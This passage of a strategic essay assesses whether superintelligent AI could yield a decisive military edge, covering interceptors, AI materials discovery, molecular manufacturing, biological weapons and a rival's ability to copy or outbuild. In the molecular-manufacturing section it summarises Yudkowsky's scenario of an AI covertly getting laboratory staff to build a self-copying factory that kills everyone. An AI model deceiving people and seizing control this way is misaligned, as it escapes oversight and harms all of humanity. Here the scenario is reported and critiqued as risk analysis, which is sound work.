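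If those prices are even roughly right, a rich state could afford to shoot at every balloon, and decoys would lose much of their value. But adding a balloon would still cost the rival far less than countering it would cost the defender. Each extra balloon would require eleven kill vehicles, which would cost about $1.65 million. The defender would need lasers or better sensors to avoid that disadvantage. It would also need some protection against a trick that defeats every kill vehicle at once.

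Like Aschenbrenner's robot factories, this reply works through production. If the rival added 100 warheads a year, each with ten balloons, the defender would need about 600 more rockets a year to keep up, more than 13 times the current American stock.

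## Could new materials, molecular machines or biology create a new class of weapon?

Hunting submarines and stopping missiles depend heavily on how many sensors or interceptors a side can build. Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to invent entirely new kinds of weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts weapons of mass destruction with thousandfold increases in destructive power, but gives no evidence for that figure.

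Most ideas for such weapons are too vague to assess, but claims about three fields are fairly specific. Better materials would mainly improve existing weapons. If machines that build things molecule by molecule could also copy themselves, they might turn one good design into a huge number of weapons within weeks. A contagious disease spreads without a factory.

### Coatings, batteries and superconductors

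Pruet and colleagues list a few advances that could upset deterrence, all in fields where they think some progress is likely within a few decades. One is a coating that absorbs radar or infrared. A radar's range *R* against a target depends on the target's radar cross-section *σ*, which measures how much of the signal it reflects back:

$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's reflection because the signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back. A coating that cut the reflection to a sixteenth would therefore only halve the range. Cutting it to a ten-thousandth would reduce a range of 400 kilometres to 40, and the defender would need 100 times as many radars to cover the same area.

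That would be an enormous gain, but the rival could still respond by building radars, switching to wavelengths that the coating absorbs badly, or looking for the heat that the engines must give off. Pruet and colleagues expect stealthier aircraft and ships to make warning harder. They also think a race between stealth and surveillance would leave states less certain that their nuclear forces could survive an attack.

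Their table also includes denser batteries for drones. Today's lithium-ion cells store roughly 250 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram. Petrol stores about 12,000, and a small engine might turn a quarter of that into useful work. Even a battery that stored five times as much as today's would carry less usable energy than the same weight of fuel, so its main advantages in the air would be quietness and simplicity.

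A better battery would help much more under water, where an engine has no air to burn fuel with. The power a drone needs to push through water rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so its range falls with roughly the square of its speed. Ten times the energy would take it ten times as far at the same speed, or the same distance about three times as fast. That could make it much better at following submarines. But drones like these are useful partly because their owner can accept losing them, so better batteries would probably make having large numbers of them more valuable.

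Superconductors carry electricity without resistance. Superconductors that needed less cooling would help detect submarines magnetically, though the ocean's magnetic noise would limit the improvement, and they could make ship motors smaller. Chemical Processing's *AI Accelerates Search For Higher-Temperature Superconductors* reports that all known superconductors need extreme cold or enormous pressure. In 2023, a South Korean team claimed to have made one that worked at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reproduce the result.

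### What AI has found so far

In November 2023, Google DeepMind claimed to have increased the number of known stable crystals almost tenfold. Chemists call a compound stable if no mixture of other known compounds, made from the same elements, has a lower energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used neural networks called GNoME to predict these energies. They swapped some elements in known crystals for others and kept the most promising candidates. They then checked these with a slower physics calculation and retrained the networks on the results. Over six rounds, the share of candidates that passed rose from less than 6 percent to more than 80 percent.

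GNoME produced 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with the compounds already in databases. Of these, 381,000 still looked stable when the new structures were also compared with each other. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable structures, so its calculations can describe real crystals. But this match doesn't show how many of the rest would fail if someone tried to make them.

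Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of new, credible and useful compounds in DeepMind's list of stable structures. They picked ten of the structures at random, and all ten were closely related to known crystals. About 11 percent of the list contains highly radioactive elements, some of which are almost impossible to obtain in quantity. DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic.

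Their most serious objection is that the calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, at which similar metals can settle into separate, orderly positions in the crystal. In a furnace, the atoms usually mix, so a program may list many "new" compounds that would all turn out to be the same familiar alloy when made.

The same problem undermined a second announcement, published on the same day as GNoME. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its robots mixed and heated powders, examined the products with X-rays and tried another recipe when one failed. The team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

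*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of A-Lab's compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known materials in which the atoms had mixed. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues reduced the count to 36 out of 57 after checking the data by hand and finding four results inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) still credits A-Lab with showing that robots can run a whole campaign of experiments, which seems fair.

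In a more recent test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases of predicted compounds listed as stable or nearly so. Only eight formed the predicted structure or a close variant, and chemists had already reported three of those. Three others were completely new, but all contained platinum, which is too expensive for most bulk uses.

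The same experiment also gives some reason for optimism. Eleven of the 34 candidates passed three simple checks: their atoms were unlikely to mix, their energy was low enough and vibrations would not break their crystals apart. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues derived the checks largely from these same results, so the checks still need to be tested on other compounds. They also cite an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within a chemical family that experts understand well, and a superhuman chemist might understand every family that well.

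AI has had similar results with superconductors. Alibaba's research institute, Damo Academy, unveiled an AI agent that had found four new ones (Chang 2026, *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*). The agent screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of processor time and picked out 68,000 candidates (赵 2026, *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, *China Science Daily*). Researchers have made and tested four of them. The best superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin, or about minus 267 degrees Celsius.

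An international group called SuperC used machine learning to find two more superconductors. They work below about 0.81 and 0.95 kelvin, according to Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026). All six AI-guided discoveries are much less practical than materials found in the 1980s, which superconduct above 77 kelvin and can therefore be cooled with cheap liquid nitrogen.

Researchers have made progress in predicting superconductors. People have found more than 7,000, mostly by luck, and theory had predicted only about 20 of them, according to SuperC's leader, Päivi Törmä, in SciTechDaily's *The Search for Room Temperature Superconductors Just Got a Huge AI Boost*. SuperC hopes to find one that works at room temperature by 2033. Nobody knows whether such a material can exist at ordinary pressure.

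### From a compound to a part

AI has predicted millions of stable structures, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them by the time the predictions were published, according to *From prediction to realization*. Making a compound is also easier than turning it into a usable material. Engineers can't tell from a few grams of powder whether a turbine blade made from it would crack, whether a factory could shape and join the material, or whether the thousandth batch would match the first.

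Those questions can take decades to answer. General Electric began working on ceramic composites for jet engines in the 1980s, and the first airliner engine with such parts in its turbine entered service in 2016. Price and safety can also keep a good material out of use. In 1987, chemists at a US Navy laboratory made CL-20, an explosive more powerful than the standard ones. It was expensive and easier to set off by accident, and few American weapons use it even now.

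Several companies are trying to shorten the process with robotic laboratories. Radical AI, a New York firm, can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*. At that rate, it would test about 9,000 a year. One of its main investors is the venture arm of RTX, which makes missiles and jet engines. Rock-Torcivia also reports an industry estimate that AI could cut materials development from the usual 10 to 20 years to one or two in some cases. MIT News quotes the journalist David Rotman making a similar forecast, on the condition that the companies succeed.

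Such laboratories work best with materials that are easy to make. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of tiny light-emitting crystals and then scaled up production thirtyfold, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. Weapons often need metals and ceramics that a factory must heat, press and machine in many steps. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) calls automated work on materials that need such complex processing a significant unsolved challenge.

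A shortage of data makes this harder. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (2026), Smit and Garcia argue that AI will need deep chemical insight as well as data to turn predictions into real materials. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a forum post, points out that every new measurement takes time and money, and that people understand the underlying physics too poorly to replace the measurements with simulations. AI therefore tends to do better at improving known materials than at finding radically new ones, according to Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery*. Dogus Cubuk, who helped develop GNoME, used to be cautious for similar reasons. He now thinks the path forward is clearer, and co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised the $300 million.

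Improving known materials might be enough for a useful design lead. A superhuman designer could avoid much of the delay by looking for an alloy that existing factories can cast. But the strength of chemical bonds limits every structural material, and no designer can change it. The strongest commercial carbon fibres break at a stress of about 7 gigapascals. The best individual carbon nanotubes break at about 100 gigapascals, but nobody can yet turn them into large parts of the same strength. So even near-perfect materials might be only about fifteen times as strong as the best fibres on sale. A lighter, tougher missile would improve the exchange ratio, but a large enough number of ordinary missiles could still offset that advantage.

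### A factory that can build another factory

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products with programmed machines that place molecules one at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). His machines would hold a reactive molecule at the tip of a tiny arm and press it against the right place on the product, so that a bond formed only there. He argued that such machines could make diamond-like materials almost free of defects.

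One such arm would be too slow to be useful on its own. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build it. Drexler's proposal therefore needs an immense number of arms working at once, and the obvious way to get them is to have the first machines build more. In *Nanosystems*, he estimated that a one-kilogram factory could make its own weight in products in about an hour.

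If those products are more factories, the total grows exponentially. Starting from a mass *M*₀ that doubles in time *d*, the mass after time *t* is

$$M(t) = M_0 \, 2^{t/d}$$

One kilogram becomes about 1,000 tonnes after 20 doublings. That would take 20 hours if the mass doubled every hour, or 20 months if it doubled every month.

Under these conditions, a design lead turns directly into production. Suppose both sides have such factories, but the rival starts with ten times as many. That advantage is about 3.3 doublings, so if each doubling takes a month, the leader can cancel it by starting a little over three months earlier. A million-to-one advantage would be worth only 20 months. A rival with ordinary factories, however large its industry, would fall behind almost as soon as the leader had a working machine.

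This is the best case for a weapons breakthrough that could beat greater numbers, but it works by letting the leader build more weapons. The leader's factories would eventually have to stop doubling, because they need energy, raw materials and somewhere to put their waste heat. A rival with more land and electricity might then outproduce the leader, but it would probably have lost the war already unless it had obtained the design by then.

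### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he made two objections to machines that assemble things atom by atom. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and that the mechanical fingers needed to control them all would not fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom that bonds easily to the product would also bond easily to the tool holding it.

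Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that hold every atom. In his designs, the machine brings two molecules together in the right position, and they react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes do something similar in every living cell, and ribosomes build proteins by following instructions in genes. So molecular machines that build other machines can exist.

In an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley used this example against Drexler. He argued that machines that work like enzymes would need water and could make only the sort of things living cells make, which do not include steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would work without water, by moving reactive parts mechanically. Smalley said that this brought back the problem of the fingers, and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

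Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley's reply about enzymes showed a real gap in Drexler's case. Biology proves that warm, wet molecular machines can make proteins, but not that dry, rigid ones can make diamond, and nobody had built even a simple example of the dry, rigid kind.

The physicist Richard Jones has made a more careful criticism. At the molecular scale, heat keeps parts jiggling, surfaces stick together, and the atoms on a freshly made surface often rearrange themselves. Living cells use this jiggling, whereas Drexler's gears and arms would have to resist it. Jones thinks copying biology is more promising, but a factory that worked that way would probably make something more like tissue than missiles.

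Errors could also stop the copying. If a machine consists of *n* parts, and each has a chance *e* of going in wrongly, the chance of a perfect copy is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

At one error per billion atoms, about as accurate as a cell copying its DNA, an arm of four million atoms would come out perfect 99.6 percent of the time, but a machine of a billion atoms only 37 percent of the time. A good designer could allow for some errors by adding spare parts or inspecting the copies, as cells do. Drexler expected his machines to be far more accurate than cells, but no experiment has tested this.

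In 2006, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed Drexler's proposal and found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become. It recommended experiments to find out. That judgement is still reasonable, because calculations alone have neither ruled out the design nor shown that anyone could build it.

### Yudkowsky's use of the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, often uses molecular machines to illustrate how this might happen. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagined an AI sending designs to commercial laboratories, whose staff would unknowingly make the parts of a crude molecular factory. That factory would build better machines, which would copy themselves around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He called this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could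 do, since a smarter mind might think of something better.

Yudkowsky describes an AI acting for itself, but a state that controlled the AI could use it in the same way. In his scenario there would be few factories for anyone to notice, because the first stage uses existing laboratories and the later stages need almost none.

The weakest step is designing the first machine. It would have to work after few or no experiments, and nobody has seen anything like it work. Yudkowsky points to proteins, whose shapes many scientists once thought too difficult to predict. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century, and no similar collection exists for molecular factories. A superintelligence might need less data, or might design experiments that supplied the data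 quickly, but each round of experiments would still take time and give someone a chance to notice.

Some critics add that bacteria have had billions of years to become efficient at copying themselves and may already be close to the physical limits. This makes an artificial competitor harder to design, but does not rule one out. Evolution works through small changes, and organisms have to survive each one, so it may never have reached some good designs. Solar panels, for example, turn a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than plants do.

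Molecular machines that copied themselves uncontrollably would produce heat, which would give some warning. Robert Freitas, a researcher who supports molecular manufacturing, calculated in 2000 that machines consuming the world's living matter over 20 months would warm the planet by about 4 degrees. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect. But early detection would help only if there were some way to destroy them.

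### What chemists have built

In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, using the tip of a microscope to drag them across a metal surface a few degrees above absolute zero. This took about 22 hours. In 2003, a group in Japan used a similar tip to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place, purely by mechanical force. Drexler's machines would have to perform that kind of operation millions of times faster, and at temperatures where a factory could run.

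Chemists have made more progress with molecules that float in liquid. In 2013, a team at the University of Manchester described a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular thread, collecting three building blocks in order and joining them. The molecule took many hours to join the three, whereas a ribosome joins several every second. Other laboratories fold DNA into boxes, levers and simple walking machines, and researchers now use AI to help design proteins that have never existed in nature. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular machine that can copy itself from simple chemicals.

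Drexler's recent writing depends much less on molecular machines. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he predicts that AI will let people design, build and deploy almost any complex system quickly and on a large scale. He thinks this could change the military balance within years, possibly months. But he doubts either side in an AI arms race could be confident of winning, because neither could predict what weapons the other would invent. He therefore wants governments to plan for deploying defences together under agreed checks. If he is right about the speed, ordinary robot factories could have some of the effect he once expected from molecular ones, even with doubling times of months or years instead of hours.

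### Weapons that spread by themselves

Contagious disease is the only existing weapon that reproduces itself. A missile force needs a new missile for every target, whereas a disease needs only a few initial infections and then spreads from person to person. Greater production capacity would therefore not help either the attacker or its rival much.

This makes biology a strange choice for the richer or more advanced side. Aschenbrenner warns that advances in biology could make such weapons cheap enough for terrorists, and that AI could remove North Korea's shortage of skilled scientists. American officials faced a similar problem in 1969, when President Nixon ended the country's biological weapons programme. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons, and that its biological programme would only show poorer countries how to get a cheap substitute.

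There is little public evidence about how much a superhuman designer could add. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the threshold concerns present models, which are well short of superintelligence.

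In the main laboratory experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly gave 153 novices either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial shows that in mid-2025 AI could not quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about how much newer models could help experts, and almost none about what a superhuman designer might invent.

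### Why states have rarely used them

Armed forces have usually found disease a poor weapon because it works slowly and they can't control it. Victims fall ill days or weeks after an attack, when the battle may already be over. Weather, chance and the behaviour of frightened people affect how far the disease spreads. A disease that does not pass between people is easier to control, but the attacker has to produce and deliver enough of it to reach every target, as with any other weapon.

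Disease can also harm the side that uses it. In 1942, Japanese forces spread disease in eastern China and then advanced into the same area, where about 10,000 of their own troops reportedly became infected. Accidents are another danger. In 1979, a leak from a Soviet military laboratory killed at least 66 people in the surrounding city.

The Soviet Union is also the strongest counterexample to the claim that states consider biological weapons useless. It signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of employees. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons might have some value in a major war. But they never used them against a nuclear rival, and the weapons gave them no visible advantage in the Cold War.

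A superhuman designer might make a disease more predictable, but could not test it on a real population without starting the attack. The attacker would therefore have to trust a forecast of how billions of people would behave and how the disease would change as it spread, and an error could kill the attacker's own citizens.

### Protecting one's own side first

Aschenbrenner suggests that an attacker might have a cure and withhold it from its enemy. If that worked, it would remove the most obvious reason not to use a contagious weapon. However, the attacker would still need a huge amount of production to protect its whole population.

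Covid-19 vaccination shows how much work it takes to protect a whole population. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials and approval took until December, and vaccinating the public took much longer. More than two years later, about a fifth of Americans had still not had a single dose, although the vaccine was free and people were dying of the disease. Even 99 percent coverage would leave about 3.4 million of the country's 340 million people unprotected.

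A state could not easily hide a programme on that scale. It would need a reason to give everyone a medicine for a disease that nobody had, and millions of people would handle the doses. If a rival's scientists obtained a dose, they could find out what it protected against and start making their own. The rival might also conclude that an attack was coming and strike first. Allies, trading partners and citizens abroad would need protection too, or the attacker would have to accept their deaths.

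An AI that could design a disease could probably also help defenders design treatments. Clean indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases, even before anyone has identified them. These measures depend heavily on production, since a country needs enough filters and masks for everyone. Such defenses might not stop every weapon a superintelligence could devise, but they would make a weapon's effects harder for the attacker to predict.

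### Killing a population does not disarm it

Even a disease that killed most of a country's people would leave its missiles intact, and launching them takes very few people. A submarine crew on patrol may spend two or three months isolated from everyone on land. Britain's sealed letters to its submarine commanders and Russia's Perimeter system, if it still works, are already meant for a situation in which most of the government is dead.

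Disease would also give the victim's leaders more time to respond than a missile attack, perhaps days or weeks. At first they might not know whether the epidemic was natural or who had caused it, and an attacker could hope that this doubt would prevent retaliation. But if one country's people stayed healthy while everyone else fell ill, others would suspect that country. A government that expected to lose most of its population would also have little left to fear from nuclear war.

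The attacker would therefore still need a disarming first strike or a near-perfect missile defence, and if it had either, it would gain little from the disease. Without one of them, using the disease would start a nuclear war, and the victim would have perhaps weeks to choose its targets.

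## Could a rival copy, counter or outbuild the new weapon in time?

In the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union relied on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons and had no nuclear submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States acquired a finished intercontinental missile then. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could better protect its weapons, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack first. In reality, new weapons arrived slowly enough for both sides to adapt. According to the essay, AI-driven military research would probably leave a rival less time.

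### What an AI lead is worth

Suppose the leader's AI makes weapons development *s* times as fast as usual, and the rival gets equally good AI *L* years later. Until then, the leader makes *s* years of ordinary progress every year while the rival makes one. Its design lead, in years, grows to

$$G = L(s-1)$$

and then stops growing, because both sides now work at the same speed. For a one-year lead in AI to be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could be, development would have to run about twenty times as fast as usual. By Amdahl's law, that is impossible if more than about 5 percent of the work can't be hurried. The table shows the largest possible design lead, assuming that AI does all the thinking instantly.

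| Share of the work that can't be hurried | Fastest possible development | Design lead from 7 months' lead in AI | From 1 year | From 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 times | 5 months | 8 months | 2 years |
| 20% | 5 times | 2 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 5 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 11 years | 19 years | 57 years |

Pimpale puts the current American lead over China in AI at seven months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though the gap has ranged from about four to fourteen. These estimates compare models that people outside the companies can test, so either country may have something better in secret. If seven months is about right, the lead would be worth 20 years of weapons progress only if at least 97 percent of the work can be sped up.

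The lead could grow. Pimpale suspects that American and Chinese models are close partly because secrets leak easily, and expects governments to guard those secrets better. AI that helps improve AI could also widen a small gap. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of only months could be enough militarily if it were the difference between roughly human-level AI and vastly smarter AI.

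But smarter AI does not remove the limit in the table, because that limit applies even if thinking is instant. If 10 percent of the work can't be hurried, a seven-month lead in AI can't produce much more than a five-year lead in weapons design. To gain more, the AI would have to find weapons that need less testing and building, or use cyberattacks, which need hardly any. A three-year lead in AI is much more dangerous, because on the same assumption it would produce a 27-year design lead, about as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991.

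Even a 20-year design lead might not last long. Iraq could not have made 20 years of progress in time to matter, but a rival with AI as good as the leader's could do so in about a year. The leader would therefore have roughly the length of its original AI lead to build the new weapon in useful numbers and take advantage of it.

### Copying the weapon

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are much harder to copy than older ones. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Small faults in how the parts work together can ruin the whole aircraft. Engineers learn to avoid these faults through years of experience, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint.

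Rivals have copied some new weapons much faster than others. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made every earlier battleship obsolete when it entered service in 1906. Germany, which had good shipyards and steelworks, had similar ships in service within three years. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, although Chinese spies had stolen a great deal of data on American aircraft. For years, the J-20 flew with Russian engines because China struggled to make good enough ones.

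China has since put its own engines in the J-20 and built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. Copying was slow, but it worked. If copying an AI-designed weapon also took twelve years, a rival would be in serious trouble, because the leader could have replaced the weapon with a better one several times by then.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a weapon spreads slowly if it costs a lot or requires a military to reorganise itself. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise, and few navies ever mastered them. But although Britain finished the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, the United States and Japan had stronger carrier forces by 1941. The country that invents a weapon may therefore be slower to use it well than a rival whose commanders are more willing to change.

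### Stealing the designer

Gilli and Gilli's argument is about stealing weapons designs. A rival that stole the AI itself could use it to explain the designs, correct the rival's engineers' mistakes and adapt the weapon to the rival's factories. The AI would also be much easier to move. Pimpale says the weights of a leading model, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run, may take up several terabytes. A fast office connection could send five terabytes in about eleven hours.

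The rival might be able to copy the AI's abilities without stealing its weights. Pimpale points out that other laboratories quickly reproduced the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model. Laboratories can also use distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The American company Anthropic has accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Aschenbrenner expects a decisive American advantage if the United States keeps its lead, but he warned in 2024 that China could steal the key methods or the finished AI's weights and build superintelligence itself.

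A rival that stole the AI would still need computers to run it, but having fewer of them matters less once the AI thinks very fast. In the twelve-year programme that is 90 percent thinking, a rival whose chip shortage limited its AI to ten times human speed, instead of 100 times, would finish only about a year later.

Stolen knowledge cannot replace materials, though. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, and thinks the shortage of uranium did more to determine when the bomb was ready.

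A shortage of the unwritten skills that mass production needs could also slow a rival that stole the design, but it would slow the inventor too. Unless AI can replace those skills, the side with more experienced factory workers might be the first to make the new weapon in large numbers, even if the other side designed it.

### Countering the weapon

A rival may not need to copy the weapon if it can find a cheaper way to defeat it. Weisiger expects rivals to target every significant advantage. In Ukraine, both armies answered the growing number of drones with radio jamming and with nets, some of them ordinary fishing nets. Engineers then built drones that trail a thin optical cable and can't be jammed, though nets can still catch them.

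Weisiger also expects that a military AI would have blind spots at first, as today's AI does, and that a motivated enemy would look for them. He thinks a superhuman planner could find the best gamble available, but that better judgement can't always remove the risk from a plan. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 led to the fall of France, but the French and British might have cut the German army off if they had understood the plan sooner.

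A good countermeasure also puts more strain on resupply, which Weisiger expects to limit even the side with the best AI. If a state builds *p* new weapons a month and loses a fraction *δ* of those in the field each month, the number in the field settles at

$$N = \frac{p}{\delta}$$

A state that builds 1,000 of a weapon a month and loses 10 percent of those in the field each month can sustain a force of 10,000. If an enemy countermeasure raises the loss rate to 50 percent, the state can sustain only 2,000, the same drop that bombing four fifths of its factories would cause.

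Pimpale replies that the leader can develop answers to countermeasures faster than the rival can develop the countermeasures. Suppose each new version of a weapon works until the rival fields a countermeasure *b* months later, and the leader then needs *a* months to field an improved version. The weapon works for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the rival takes twelve months to counter the weapon and the leader takes three to overcome each counter, the weapon works 80 percent of the time, which could easily win a conventional war. But the result depends on how long each answer takes to make, as well as on who has the better AI. If the rival can hang up nets in two weeks and the leader still needs three months to redesign and build its drones, the weapon works only about 14 percent of the time.

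A leader planning a disarming first strike could choose its moment, so it wouldn't need to stay ahead all the time. But it would need several advantages at once, and it would have to know when it had them. A shorter AI Frontiers article by Pimpale lists five technical tasks that an attacker must accomplish together, from preventing a launch on warning to stopping whatever the victim fires back. If the attacker is ahead on each task 80 percent of the time, and the five are independent, it is ahead on all of them about a third of the time. If it is ahead on each half the time, that falls to 3 percent.

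### Two to five years to breakout

Breakout time is how long a state would need to turn a sufficient lead in AI into a usable decisive advantage. Pimpale estimates two to five years for a disarming strike backed by missile defence. The lower end looks optimistic, because Pimpale says missile defence is what makes the plan workable and estimates that it alone would take three to five years to build.

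The rival can respond in time if noticing the threat and fielding an answer together take less than the breakout time. Suppose breakout takes the leader four years and the rival notices after one. The rival then has three years, which is probably long enough to build more mobile launchers, dig shelters and keep more of its existing submarines at sea, but not to design and build a new class of submarine.

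The leader could try to hide its preparations. Pimpale suggests that it might disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, but one successful spy could expose the plan. Hiding a missile defence would be much harder, because a state can't easily pass off a huge fleet of interceptors as anything else. If the leader built its defences openly, the rival might give in without a fight, but it would also have years to work on countermeasures. Pimpale concedes that ensuring some weapons survive is usually easier than stopping all of them.

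Today's lead in AI would run out long before the leader had finished building its missile defence. If the rival got equally good AI after seven months, the leader would be between an eighth and a fifth of the way through. But Pimpale's scenario is set in the mid-2030s and assumes that one country has pulled significantly ahead by then.

### Outbuilding the leader

A new design still needs factories, and the leader's factories may be smaller. If both states eventually have the same design, the one that can make more of it gains more from it. Suppose the rival starts production *L* years after the leader but builds *m* times as many weapons a year. It catches up with the leader's total after a further

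$$t = \frac{L}{m-1}$$

years. If the rival is a year late but builds three times as fast, it catches up in six months.

China's factories produce about 1.7 times as much as America's, measured by value. If that ratio held for the new weapon and China started seven months after the United States, it would catch up ten months after starting. The ratio would depend heavily on the weapon. China builds far more ships and small drones than the United States does, but it has no such advantage in space rockets.

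A radically better weapon can harm the leading state by making its existing weapons obsolete. Before the *Dreadnought*, Britain had far more battleships than Germany. Afterwards, both countries had to start again with the new type. Britain stayed ahead by outbuilding Germany, and when war began in 1914, Britain had about 20 of the new battleships in service and Germany had about 15.

Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to put the leader in AI ahead in production too, so that its economy would "trounce" those behind within a decade. This is a serious answer to the claim that the larger manufacturer would win, but it works only if the rival can't automate soon afterwards.

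Suppose the rival's industry starts three times as large and grows 5 percent a year, while the leader's automated industry grows 30 percent a year. The leader's output relative to the rival's grows about 24 percent a year, so the leader needs just over five years to catch up. If the rival automates after one year and then grows just as fast, it keeps most of its original advantage. If it takes three years to automate, it still has more than one and a half times the leader's output.

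If the leader's industry grew faster, doubling every year, it would catch up in about 1.7 years, but no large country has ever doubled its industrial output in a year. Aschenbrenner himself expects the largest AI training centres to need 100 gigawatts of electricity, and considers it quite plausible that China would outbuild the United States at that scale.

### Decisive economic advantage

These calculations assume that a rival can catch up in AI. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when a rival could not catch up. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that keeps reinforcing itself, so that nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time.

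His model compares a leader and a follower. Let *x* measure how much better the leader's AI is, and *z* how much more widely its economy uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. After any head start has ended, and if neither side is short of computer hardware, the gaps change as follows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The sign of *λₓ* matters most. If it is negative, the follower copies the leader's AI faster than the leader can pull away, whereas if it is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap grows by itself. At 0.5, the highest value Sytsma allows, the logarithm of the gap doubles about every 1.4 years. A leader whose AI was twice as good as the follower's would have AI four times as good after 1.4 years and sixteen times as good after 2.8.

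The gap can also grow when *λₓ* is negative. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (*β*), and better AI is worth using more widely (*ρ*). Suppose copying alone would close each gap at 20 percent a year, so *λₓ* and *λ_z* are both −0.2. The lead still grows if *β* times *ρ* is more than 0.04. In practice, the leader would soon run short of computers, so the full model also tracks hardware. A third way to stay ahead is to spend the extra income from AI on more hardware, which brings in still more income.

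Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. After 20 years, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in about half the runs. The follower had caught up or was catching up in about a fifth. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

The finding that half the runs ended in dominance depends heavily on the range of *λₓ* Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress was assumed to feed on itself in about five eighths of the runs. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The model therefore shows what would probably happen if AI progress fed on itself strongly enough to outpace copying, but not how likely such strong feedback is.

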